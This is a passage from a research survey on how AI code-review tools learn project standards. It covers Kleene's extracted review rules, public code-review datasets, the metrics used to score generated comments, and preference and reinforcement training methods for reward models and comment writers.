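2. Kleene tests whether a model would make the same comment unaided. It restores the code to the version that the reviewer saw, hides the comment, and has a model review the change up to three times. Another model judges whether any of the resulting comments describes the same issue. If one does, no rule is needed.
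3. If none does, the model drafts a rule. It merges drafts that make the same point and drops any that an existing rule already covers.
4. Kleene tries the draft on the original change and on an invented example of the same problem. If the reviewing agent misses the original problem, the model makes the rule more specific. If the agent misses the invented one, the model makes the rule more general. The process keeps the most general wording that passes both checks.
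5. The finished rule goes into a folder for its repository. In later reviews, an agent reads a short description of when each rule applies, opens the rules that seem relevant, and names the rule behind each comment it drafts.

The second step gives a rough measure of how often a model needs to be told. Kleene's records contain results for 974 threads, slightly more than passed the screening, because the early logs were incomplete and the steps did not always run in order. In 627 threads (64%), the model never made the reviewer's point. For the other 36%, a written rule would have added little. The 64% doesn't apply to review comments in general, since the screening had already removed most threads. It may also include points that the model missed but could have worked out from the code.

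Both checks in the fourth step use only changes that the agent should comment on, so they don't test whether it stays silent when it should. In Lahiri's terms, the process tests whether a rule is complete but not whether it is sound. A rule that is too broad can therefore pass, and the process favours broad wording.

### What happened to the rules in use

Asada and colleagues analysed 65 days of use, from July to September 2026. Of the rules in place during that time, 464 had a chance to apply, in the sense that the reviewing agent ran at least once in the rule's repository. They then counted how many rules reached each later stage:

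| Stage reached | Rules | Share of the 464 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent named the rule in a draft comment | 259 | 55.8% |
| Kleene did not withhold at least one such comment | 195 | 42.0% |
| Kleene recorded a code change after one | 94 | 20.3% |

The biggest loss comes at the start, where 205 rules never appeared in any comment. Those rules may have been useless, or the situations they describe may not have arisen. The agent may also have overlooked them, or read them and correctly decided that they didn't apply. Kleene doesn't log which rules the agent opens, so its records can't distinguish these cases. If the agent had named rules at random within each repository, about 130 would still have gone unnamed.

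Not all of the 94 rules at the end are clear successes either. Kleene can apply fixes automatically, so a recorded change doesn't show that the developer agreed with the rule. But for 77 of the rules, at least one change came from a session in which the developer decided how to handle each comment.

The records support the claim that written rules let people share standards. In 180 cases, Asada and colleagues could trace a comment that led to a code change back to a particular earlier review thread. In 122 of them, the person running the later review had taken no part in that thread.

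The usefulness of a rule was hard to predict. Asada and colleagues tried to do so from features such as its length and whether it contained an example. Keeping the top-ranked half of the rules in each repository would have preserved 53.8% of the rules that later produced a comment that Kleene did not withhold, compared with 49.2% for a random half. The difference could easily be due to chance. Retiring rules therefore seems to require evidence from use, and how often the agent names a rule is poor evidence. Asada and colleagues read all the comments that named any of 12 rules. Excluding the 24 comments they had used to choose and study the rules, 45 of the remaining 79 requested no change, and 27 of those 45 stated that the rule applied. One such comment in the full set named a rule against duplicated code but did not request a change, because the developer had already noted the duplication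 and linked to an open issue.

### What extraction added

Asada and colleagues also compared the same 12 rules with the threads they came from. Of the 56 clauses that later comments relied on, only 2 were explicit in the source thread. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something in the thread, and the researchers could find no source passage for the remaining 16. Each of the 12 rules had at least one clause that went beyond its source.

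In one thread, a reviewer suggested setting a minimum and maximum number of items in a list of `ids`, and showed the two settings to use. The extracted rule kept this instruction but added a reason that was not in the reviewer's comment. It said that without an upper limit, the number of queries and external calls grows with the list. Two months later, a developer added an error notification inside a loop that ran once for each record. The agent objected, citing the rule, because the notification made an external call for every record. Kleene recorded the problem as fixed. The objection may well have been sensible, but it was based entirely on the added reason.

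These counts describe only 12 rules, not Kleene's rules in general. The researchers chose rules that had produced both comments Kleene showed and comments it withheld. A language model divided the rules into clauses and classified them. One author then checked each rule as a whole and found the classification supported for 11 of the 12.

### Original comments compared with extracted rules

If extraction changes this much, a team might do better to give the model the original comments. Asada and colleagues tested this with five rules that state an exception, constructing four code changes for each rule, 20 in total. Ten changes had a problem that the reviewing model should report. Five did not involve the situation the rule describes, and in the last five the rule's exception applied, so requesting the change would be wrong. The model reviewed each change three times, once with no added knowledge,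 once with the original thread, and once with the extracted rule. One author graded the results without being told which condition each came from.

| Knowledge supplied | Problems fully reported (of 10) | Wrongful demands where the rule's situation was absent (of 5) | Wrongful demands where its exception applied (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original thread | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Extracted rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

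The original threads were surprisingly effective. One was a single sentence asking a colleague to write out `opportunity` in full. Given only this, the model flagged the abbreviated names `bk` and `phone_num` in new code, which it had not done without the thread.

The model reported two more problems when given the extracted rule than when given the thread. In both cases, the model given the thread described the underlying problem but left out a detail the grading required. The 95% confidence interval for this 20-point advantage runs from 0 to 40 points, so the rules may have added nothing. The evidence is stronger that the thread helps compared with no knowledge, with a benefit of 50 points and an interval from 10 to 90.

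The evidence on wrongful demands is even weaker. Given the original threads, the model demanded a change in four of the five cases where the exception applied, compared with two when given the rules. That would be expected if the threads left out the exceptions, but a difference of two cases proves very little. For two of the 20 changes, both testing an exception, the researchers could not confirm the exception from the code and relied on the rule alone.

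A larger comparison comes from the Linux kernel, whose developers review changes on public mailing lists. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn past discussions into structured records of design decisions. Each record gives the options considered, the arguments for and against them, when each applies, and the outcome. These records keep more of the discussion than a rule does. Ten developers rated a sample of them for faithfulness to the discussion, giving an average of 3.6 out of 4.

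Zhou and colleagues then tested whether an agent could identify 79 design trade-offs that human reviewers had raised. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of its findings that were right with the share of the trade-offs it found, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent scored 0.173 unaided, 0.211 with similar past emails and 0.259 with the structured records. But the version with the records also had a procedure for planning its review and checking each concern against the current code. Adding this procedure brought the largest single improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of rewriting the emails. All three scores are also low, so the agent still lacks most of what the kernel's reviewers know about design.

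### Whose standard the rule is

A rule like the one about list sizes comes only partly from the reviewer, who asked for two settings. A model supplied the principle that the agent later enforced. Asada and colleagues describe no step in which the original reviewer approves the wording. A developer who sees a comment based on such a rule could reasonably assume that a colleague had once asked for the same thing, but the model may have added the demand based on general notions of good code.

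The added conditions may, however, improve the rule. A reviewer who comments on one line is writing to a colleague who can see the code, so the reviewer does not need to explain when the advice would not apply. Anyone who turns the comment into a general rule has to supply that information. AutoCommenter's flags drew objections when a rule lacked an exception, and Aggarwal and Ghalaty's team had to add a condition to a rule that people had written. The reviewer may also have had the added reason in mind without stating it. Asada and colleagues report only that they found no source passage for the 16 clauses, and they do not judge whether the additions made the rules better or worse.

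This reply is plausible, but it defends the rule as good advice and doesn't show that the reviewer holds it. A maintainer might reject a sensible condition because the project has reasons to be stricter. An extracted rule is best treated as a proposal about what the reviewer wants until someone with authority over the code agrees to it. Written rules have an advantage here because a reviewer can read one in a minute and strike out a clause. In Aggarwal and Ghalaty's scheme, changes to the rule file go through a pull request, so the team reviews its rules the way it reviews its code. Kleene's developers could do something similar by asking reviewers to decide a few borderline cases for each new rule, including some where the agent should make no comment.

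## What code-review datasets record and omit

Kleene and ByteDance's BitsAI-CR both drew rules from old review comments. A model that learns directly from reviews needs such comments too, along with the code they refer to. Public projects contain millions of these comments. But reviewers wrote them to improve particular changes, usually for people who already knew the project, and they left a lot unsaid.

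### One review as a record

The review of the Pydantic change to extra fields would leave a record roughly like this:

| Field | In the Pydantic case | What a model could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Original change | The version that altered the core schema | Whether a change like this needs a comment |
| Comment and its line | The objection that this breaks a public interface | What to say, and where |
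| Replies | Any answer from the contributor | Whether the comment was right |
| Revised change | The version with `extras_ser_exclude_if` | How to act on a comment, and which version is better |
| Final decision | Merged or closed | Whether the project accepts the change |

The revised change is probably the most useful field for learning a standard. It forms a preference pair with the original, and nobody has to be paid to rank the two. The final decision is much less informative, because one merge or refusal covers every line of the change and every reason for it.

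Reviewers also give verdicts along the way, but these are often neutral. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) lists the four states GitHub records for a review: approved, changes requested, dismissed and commented. A "commented" review gives general feedback without approving or refusing the change, so R(*y*) can be missing even for a version that a reviewer read closely.

### From single functions to whole pull requests

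Tufano and colleagues published two early Java datasets, in 2021 and 2022. Microsoft's CodeReviewer followed in 2022 with nine languages and 1,161 projects. It stores *hunks*, blocks of changed lines with a few unchanged lines around them. The sizes below, except LAURA's, come from *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 99 papers published between 2015 and 2025.

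| Dataset | Size | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues, 2021 | 17,194 methods | Java | Revise code |
| Tufano and colleagues, 2022 | About 168,000 functions | Java | Write comments, revise code |
| CodeReviewer, 2022 | 328,000 hunks, 138,000 hunks with comments, 176,000 revisions | Nine | Predict whether a hunk needs review, write comments, revise code |
| CodeFuse-CR-Bench, 2025 | 601 examples | Python | Write structured reviews |
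| LAURA, 2025 | 301,256 changes with comments | C, C++, Java, Python | Write comments |

CodeReviewer became the standard source for many later studies. Its filtering was light. According to *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024), it excluded comments by the change's own author and treated the first remaining comment as the one to learn. No project appears in both the training and the test data, as *Prompting and Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Automated Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) explains. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising a project, but it also means the test can't measure whether a model has learned one project's standards, as a maintainer would want it to.

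Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LAURA*, collected more context for each comment: the pull request's title and description, the commit message, the file path and the complete set of changes. They took projects with at least 2,500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity) and 500 pull requests. They kept a comment only if a later commit changed code within 10 lines of it, which left 1,020,537 records. They then used fixed rules to remove comments by bots, comments of one or two words, and comments containing any non-ASCII character, which excludes most text in languages such as Chinese. That left 817,833. Finally, they used a language model to remove more than half of these as unhelpful and merged comments on the same change, which brought the total to 301,256.

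Khan and colleagues found that datasets have become more multilingual but cover a narrower range of tasks. Single-language datasets fell from 59% before the arrival of large language models to 24% since. Nearly 60% of the newer datasets concern the review itself, such as writing comments or locating problems. None has a separate task for impact analysis, or predicting which other code a change will affect, which was the Pydantic reviewer's concern.

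### Pull requests written by AI agents

Unlike these datasets, AIDev was designed to record how people review AI-written code. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), it contains 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, which its compilers identified by their bot accounts, labels and commit data. A curated subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, also includes the review comments, decisions and code changes. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the subset and Claude Code about 1%, so averages over it mostly reflect Codex.

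Unlike the older datasets, AIDev records accept-or-reject decisions on agents' own work, though it is less clear who made them. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) began with 11,048 closed pull requests and dropped 1,249 because no person had commented on them. In a separate dataset, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found 248,641 AI-written pull requests with at least one AI-written review. A model trained on those reviews would partly learn another model's standards.

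People may also comment on an agent's work to steer the agent rather than to review its code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates these comments from other human feedback. A comment telling an agent to run the tests again, for example, is little evidence of what the project accepts.

### What the record leaves out

A missing comment doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer checked the code and found nothing wrong. CodeReviewer's first task is to predict whether a hunk needs review, and the obvious examples of code that needs none are the hunks nobody commented on. But most changes at Google draw no comment beyond the approval, and reviewers probably didn't check every line of them against every standard. A missing reply is also ambiguous. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI review tool CodeRabbit left 332,693 comments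 on code in the projects studied, and developers answered 31,073 of them, or 9%. Developers may have acted on some of the rest without replying and never read others.

Reviewers can comment only on what they notice. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) presents CRBugBench, a benchmark of bugs that people later fixed, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. The original reviewers missed some of these bugs. In those cases, the review record contains the change but no mention of the bug, so a model trained on it would learn that the change needed no comment.

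Merged code can still break the project's standards. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Developers sometimes break a standard deliberately. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, CodeRabbit asked for error handling in a new function that fetched data from a server, and the developer answered that none was intended "during this prototype phase". If the project merged that function, a dataset of merged code would include it as an accepted example. The reason it was acceptable appears only in the reply, and many datasets don't keep replies.

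Some comments depend on conversations elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues give "Ditto, also change this" as an example of a comment that makes no sense on its own. Lin and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a developer reminds CodeRabbit of an earlier request to open an issue in a different project. A model given only this exchange could not tell what the earlier request had said or why the developer made it.

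A revision may also change more than the comment asked. Suppose a reviewer asks for a clearer variable name, and the author renames the variable and fixes an unrelated bug two lines below. Someone comparing the two versions could then infer that the reviewer wanted both edits. *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* shows cases from CodeReviewer in which the later edits don't appear to result from the comment. A revision may also leave out a fix that the developer agreed was needed. Some developers who agreed with CodeRabbit wrote that another pull request would fix the problem, so the change under review doesn't reflect their agreement.

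Finally, most of the data come from public projects, often chosen for their popularity. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), which uses AIDev, therefore limits its conclusions to agents' pull requests in fairly popular open-source projects and does not extend them to private, legacy or human-written code. Companies can also have labels that public projects don't, such as the links to internal guides that Google's AutoCommenter relies on.

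### Useless comments and attempts to remove them

Many recorded comments would be poor lessons even if nothing were missing. Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, drew 383 random pairs of hunk and comment from CodeReviewer's training data. Two reviewers judged whether each comment was something a model could be expected to write after seeing only the hunk. For 184 of them (48%) it was not:

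- 98 asked for no change, and 56 of these were requests for clarification.
- 61 depended on information outside the hunk.
- 25 were too vague or unsure to act on.

Other estimates are lower. Centellas-Claros and colleagues cite earlier figures of 25% and 38%, while Zhang and colleagues give about 25% for review datasets generally and 32% for CodeReviewer. The studies defined a bad comment differently, so the spread reflects the definitions as much as the data.

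Cleaning a dataset removes many poor comments but also discards good ones. Zhang and colleagues tested their language-model filter on 240 comments they had judged by hand, 65 of which were poor. The filter kept 61% of the good comments, and 91% of the comments it kept were good. They call the second figure accuracy, but it must be precision, because a filter that lost so many good comments could not be 91% accurate on this sample. These rates imply that the filter cut the share of poor comments from 27% to about 9%, and that more than half of the comments it discarded were good.

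Centellas-Claros and colleagues had less success with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The best-balanced setup raised the share of suitable comments in their sample from 52% to 71% but also discarded 40% of the suitable ones. Adding their own list of faults to the instructions made no consistent difference. Both models are old, and a current one might do better.

Filtering also requires a definition of a good comment, and the definitions used so far work better for comment-writing tools than for learning a project's standards. Zhang and colleagues instructed their filter to reject comments irrelevant to the code, such as those that only ask for work to go into a separate pull request. When they built their test set by hand, they likewise excluded "I don't think this should be part of this PR?" But that comment applies a standard many maintainers hold, that a pull request should do one thing.

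The 61 comments that depend on outside information raise the same difficulty. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that a model trained on them would learn to guess, which is true if the model sees only the hunk. But the objection to the Pydantic change might well belong to this group, because the changed lines may not show that other people's tools read core schemas. Deleting such comments would remove many of the standards a model most needs to be taught. Giving the model more of the project, which Centellas-Claros and colleagues also recommend, would allow the dataset to keep them.

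Another approach is to rewrite comments. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews* (2025) used a language model to make the comments in the largest public dataset clearer and more concise. Models trained on the result wrote more accurate comments, and the rewritten comments led to more accurate code fixes. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) includes civility among its criteria for a good comment. When a model rewrites a comment, it may add something the reviewer never said, a risk already seen in Kleene's rules.

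### Scoring a generated comment

Most early studies scored a generated comment by its similarity to the one the human reviewer wrote. The usual measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation. Let *p*₁ to *p*₄ be the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in the human comment. Then:

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *b* is a penalty for outputs shorter than the human comment, and equals 1 otherwise.

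Suppose the reviewer wrote "Add error handling to this function" and a model wrote "Add error handling to this loop" about code with no loop. The model's comment would score (5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3)^(1/4), or about 0.76. "What happens if the server call fails?" makes the same point as the reviewer's comment but would score 0 because the two share no words. A valid comment about a missing test would also score close to 0.

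Human raters can recognise the same point in different words, but they too need a recorded comment to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues had four experienced developers rate review comments from LAURA, their system for giving a language model more context and examples of similar past reviews. With GPT-4o, 20.0% of the comments fully matched what the human reviewer had raised, 22.2% partly matched, and 0.8% were misleading. The raters classed the other 57% as uncertain because these comments raised a different point without any evident error, and the raters couldn't tell from the recorded comment whether the project would have wanted it.

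Many studies now use a language model as the judge. GPT-4o graded the same LAURA outputs, which it had also written. It gave them an average of 4.86 out of 5 for covering the issues in the code, but the human raters found that only a fifth of them covered everything the reviewer had raised.

Tests give a firmer answer where they apply. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human comments into tests. A review tool comments on the original change, and a coding agent revises the code using only those comments. The tool gets credit if the revision passes the tests, so its comments don't have to match the human reviewer's wording. Of 595 comments on projects that the researchers could run, 481 became tests and only 234 passed validation. Comments on naming or clarity are hard to test, so they probably made up a large part of the losses. The benchmark also gives no credit for valid points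 that the human reviewer missed.

Two other benchmarks address that last gap. AACR-Bench adds comments written by language models and checked by people. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* points out that this can't cover problems that no model found. CRBugBench tests whether a tool finds a bug that someone later fixed, instead of relying on the original comments. It deliberately leaves the more subjective parts of review to people.

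*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite skill, acting on a review. An agent receives a problem description, a failed fix and a review of that fix, and must correct the code. The dataset includes failed fixes with reviews for 164 Python, 79 Java and 44 C++ problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 67.9% of the Python tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best scores in Java (44.3%) and C++ (22.7%). A spending limit of $2 per task lowered Claude's scores in those two languages, because Claude often reached the limit before producing a fix.

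These scores are weak evidence about reviewers' standards. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the reviews after seeing the correct fix, and functional tests decided whether the agent had succeeded, so the tasks measure T(*y*) but not R(*y*). Results also closely track those on ordinary bug fixing, with an average correlation of 0.92 across models.

### Developers' replies as labels

CodeRabbit's comments provide a second source of labels, because developers sometimes write back and explain what they think of the advice. Lin and colleagues collected 31,073 comments with replies from 239 public projects, covering September 2023 to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the suggestions and rejected 56.3%, and the other 7.3% started a discussion among people. The rejections divide as follows:

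| Reason | Share of rejections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 43.3% | A warning about endless page loading, which the server already prevented |
| Deliberate trade-off | 23.7% | Error handling left out of a prototype |
| Developer's preference | 18.3% | A loop proposed in place of repetitive but readable test lines |
| Out of scope | 10.0% | A styling warning on a change meant only to reorganise one component |
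| Already dealt with | 4.7% | A library problem that the project was already tracking |

Deliberate trade-offs and preferences account for 42% of the rejections and are the closest thing here to a record of unwritten standards. Lin and colleagues regard the advice in these cases as technically valid but at odds with how the developer wanted to work. ByteDance's Outdated Rate could show that developers ignored such advice, but not why, whereas a developer's reply often includes the reason. These cases have grown as a share of rejections by about 0.3 percentage points a month, while the share of invalid suggestions has fallen.

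The percentages cover only the 9% of comments that received a reply, and people may be more inclined to reply when they disagree. Lin and colleagues labelled 297 comments by hand and had GPT-5.1 label the rest, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). They told GPT-5.1 to count a reply as a rejection if it neither showed an intention to act nor called on another person, so it counted noncommittal answers as rejections. The labels also record developers' opinions of a tool's advice, and a developer who dismisses a suggestion may not have the authority to decide what gets merged.

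Lin and colleagues then tested whether models could predict a rejection from the comment and the code alone. The best, a small model trained on the other labelled replies, scored 76% on F1, the measure from the Linux kernel study, compared with 64% for the best large model without that training. They conclude that replies contain patterns a model can learn. But at the study's overall rejection rate, a predictor that answered "rejected" every time would score about 72%, only about four points below the best model.

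## The case for training on reviewers' judgements

The main argument for training models on reviewers' verdicts is that reviewers can often tell that a change is wrong for a project before they can name the rule it breaks. The Pydantic reviewer could object to a specific version without having a general rule about how new options should enter the core schema. A model that sees many accepted and rejected changes might learn what separates them, including standards that nobody has put into words.

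Verdicts also reflect exceptions, which written rules handle poorly. Google's AutoCommenter, for example, flagged code that reviewers would have let through. A reviewer's verdict already includes their judgement of whether a rule applies and how to balance competing concerns, as when they accept some duplication to keep an urgent fix small.

The drawback is that a verdict without a comment contains little information, so the approach needs many verdicts on changes that differ in informative ways.

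### What a developer can train

Reviewers' judgements can train models to write review comments, score changes, or write code. All three can learn from the same records, but success with one doesn't guarantee success with another. A good comment writer helps an author repair a change that is already written. A good scorer (a reward model) can pick the best of several patches without changing the model that wrote them. Only the code writer has to meet the reviewers' standards itself, and it has learned them if its first versions need less correction. Much of the research trains only a comment writer or a scorer.

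### Imitating accepted work

The simplest method is supervised training, which shows a model an input and a recorded output and makes that output more probable. For a model that writes review comments, the input is a code change and the output is the reviewer's comment. For a model that writes code, the output can be the merged code, given the task, or the revised code, given the first version and a reviewer's comment.

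Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, trained a code-writing model this way on about two million merged pull requests. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, and added a second round of training on finding and fixing the relevant code. The trained model solved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than the standard instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

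Their raw collection also contained four million unmerged pull requests, which they discarded as noise. That makes sense for imitation, since a model should not copy rejected code, but it left the model with no examples of rejection. They also took at most 2,000 pull requests from any one project and drew on more than 45,000 projects, so the model was more likely to learn habits that projects share than the standards of any one project. SWE-bench uses tests to judge code, so the gain does not show that maintainers would accept more of the model's code.

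### Learning from preference pairs

Preference learning makes use of the refused version too. The usual way to train a reward model on pairs is the Bradley-Terry method, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(*y*) is the model's score for version *y*, then:

P(accepted version preferred) = σ(r(accepted) − r(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Loss = −log σ(r(accepted) − r(rejected))

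Suppose a reward model gives the revised Pydantic change a score of 1.2 and the first version 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the probability is σ(0.8) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the revised version's score relative to the first version's. At a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two versions' scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it unchanged. The scores from a model trained this way can therefore rank two versions without indicating whether either is good enough to merge. To estimate the probability that R(*y*) = 1, the model also needs examples of changes that reviewers accepted or refused outright.

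The method also averages over disagreements. If 69 of 100 reviewers preferred the revised version, the best gap would be 0.8. The gap would be the same if the data held 69 pairs from a project that always preferred the revised version and 31 from one that always preferred the original. Unless the model can tell the projects apart, it learns a mild preference that neither project holds.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the code writer on the pairs without a separate reward model. It replaces r(*y*) with:

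β × log(π(*y*) / π₀(*y*))

Here π(*y*) is the probability of version *y* under the model being trained, π₀(*y*) is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and β is a constant the developer chooses. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the accepted version by 3 and lowered that of the rejected version by 5. The gap is then 0.1 × (3 + 5) = 0.8, and the loss is again 0.37.

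Two versions of a program usually share most of their text, so standard DPO applies much of its training to parts that did not change. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that singles out the important tokens (short pieces of text) in the rejected version. Its pairs come from debugging, with the corrected program preferred to the one before it.

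The preferences often come from another model. *Mellum* (2025) used this approach on a code-completion model that wrote verbose, hard-to-read code. It sampled several completions for the same input, had a language model score them, and used DPO to favour the higher-scoring ones. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) applied the same idea to a model that writes reviews, using 8,400 pairs drawn from 5,000 code changes. This training can improve code or comments, but it teaches the judge model's preferences, which match a project's standards only if the judge has already learned those standards.

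### How a revision can teach the wrong lesson

Code-review records provide pairs that don't depend on a judge model, because the merged version of a change is presumably better than the first. But the two versions often differ in several ways.

Suppose that the Pydantic contributor also added tests while revising the change. Take a very simple reward model with two weights, *a* for keeping old code working and *b* for including new tests. The first version does neither and scores 0, while the merged version does both and scores *a* + *b*. The loss on this pair depends only on the sum, so very different models fit it equally well:

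| *a* (compatibility) | *b* (tests) | Loss on the pair | Score of a patch that breaks old code but adds tests | Score of a patch that keeps old code working but adds no tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0 |

The reviewer's objection was about compatibility, but a model in the bottom row has learned only to give higher scores to patches with tests. The same problem arises with length if the merged version is longer. More pairs help only if some separate compatibility from these other properties, for example a revision that restores compatibility and adds no tests. Authors probably add tests, documentation and special cases in many of their revisions, so even a large dataset may contain too few such pairs. A code writer trained against the resulting score could then learn to pad its patches.

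One remedy is to select pairs that differ in a single respect. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) looked for GitHub commits (saved sets of edits) that changed one file, and had several language models discard those with more than one purpose or no clear purpose. They sorted the remaining commits by what each improved: correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. Pairs from programming contests and model-written code brought the dataset to more than 350,000 pairs.

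The largest reward model trained on these pairs chose the better version in 87.6% of the readability and maintainability tests. Athene-RM-70B, a strong general-purpose reward model, did so in 75.5%, and AceCodeRM-32B, a reward model built for code, did so in 46.4%, slightly worse than guessing. Preference training can therefore teach a reward model to judge much more than whether code works.

It is less clear that the scorer learned reviewers' standards. The test commits came from different projects and later dates than the training commits, but Paul and colleagues selected both with very similar procedures. In a typical pair, the worse version is code that the project had been using until someone improved it, so a reviewer may never have rejected it. Restricting the data to single-file edits also leaves out many changes whose main problem is their effect elsewhere in the project.

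### Pairs that differ in acceptance but not correctness

Mathlib provides a cleaner test. It is a library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. *MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) collects 3,687 pairs, each with an earlier version of a contribution and the version that Mathlib accepted. Both versions had passed the automated build, which includes checking the proofs, so the differences between them should mostly concern what reviewers look for, such as naming, documentation, generality and fit with the rest of the library.

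Existing models could not tell the versions apart. Given the code, the results of automated checks and the contributor's description, a DeepSeek model ranked the accepted version higher 51.1% of the time, and Qwen3-8B did so 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half. In a different test, coding agents judged one version at a time and could read the rest of the library. Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92.0% of the accepted versions but identified only 12.0% of the versions that weren't ready.

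None of these models had trained on the pairs, so the results suggest that reviewers have knowledge that the models lack. This supports the case for training but doesn't show that training would work. Xie and colleagues propose using the pairs to train a reward model, but leave that to future work. The labels are also imperfect, because a version counts as not ready if anyone revised it later, even if no reviewer asked for the change.

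*Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) tries to recover the reasons behind such revisions. A language model receives the user's request, the first version and the merged version, but not the human comments, and writes the comments a reviewer might have made. In one case, the first version disabled some code on 32-bit iOS, and the merged version also disabled it on Linux and Windows, so the model could explain why those systems mattered. A comment writer can learn more from such an explanation than from a bare preference. But it is a guess, and if the author made an unrelated edit, the model may invent an objection to justify it.

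### Rewarding useful comments

Supervised training penalises a model for wording a valid review comment differently from the human reviewer. Reinforcement learning can avoid this. The model writes its own comments, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early example of training on reviewers' judgements. OpenAI paid people to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe the bugs as a reviewer would. It also had people compare critiques of the same code, trained a reward model on their comparisons, and used that reward model to train CriticGPT. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT was meant to help people find mistakes in a chatbot's answers, so the experiment did not test whether a model could learn one project's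 standards.

CoRAL, which Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025) describe in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, learned from public code reviews instead. The data consist of 176,616 review rounds, each with the original code, a reviewer's comment and the revised code. Training had three steps:

1. Supervised training taught one copy of the open model CodeLlama-7B to write comments, and another copy to revise code in response to a comment.
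2. The researchers defined a reward for each generated comment.
3. Reinforcement learning trained the comment writer to earn more of that reward, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step. Without the penalty, the model might produce meaningless text that happened to score well.

They tried three rewards. One measures how close the generated comment is in meaning to the human comment. The other two pass the generated comment to the model that revises code and compare the outcome with the human author's revision. One uses the revising model's loss on the human revision, and the other uses CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU for code.

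| Reward | Median BLEU of comments (out of 100) | Average reward before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 7.05 | |
| Similar meaning to the human comment | 7.68 | 0.18 → 0.29 |
| Loss on the human revision (lower is better) | 7.31 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Similarity to the human revision (CrystalBLEU) | 8.67 | 0.77 → 0.84 |

The most successful reward depends on whether the generated comment leads to the right change in the code, and doesn't use the human comment. Ben Sghaier and colleagues give the example of a function that fetches a user's data, checks whether the result is empty, and returns an empty record if so. The comment "The code is unnecessarily complex and not well-written" is true but doesn't say what to do. A comment that suggests replacing the check with Python's `or` operator would let the second model produce the expected one-line version, and so would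 receive a higher reward.

In 1,000 comparisons, OpenAI's o3-mini preferred CoRAL's comments 70% of the time and the supervised model's 25% of the time. The researchers judged 100 pairs themselves and agreed with o3-mini on 76. This is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning made the comments more useful, though it comes mostly from a model's judgements.

The reward treats the recorded revision as the right answer, including any edits the reviewer never requested. It also depends on what the second model can do. That model sees only the file the reviewer commented on, so a comment like the Pydantic objection could get a low reward if the proper response involved other files.

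### Learning from what people merge and keep

The closest equivalent of a reviewer's verdict on a coding agent's work is whether someone merged it. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer, which they call a critic, on records from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They divided the records into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent said it had finished.

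Only 6% of the segments led to a pull request with a known outcome. For 4% of segments, the researchers could also calculate *code survival*, the share of the agent's lines that remained in the final merged change. Survival measures particular pieces of work, whereas a merge gives the same label to every segment that contributed to it. But a line can survive because nobody looked at it closely, and survival doesn't fall when a reviewer asks for something the agent left out.

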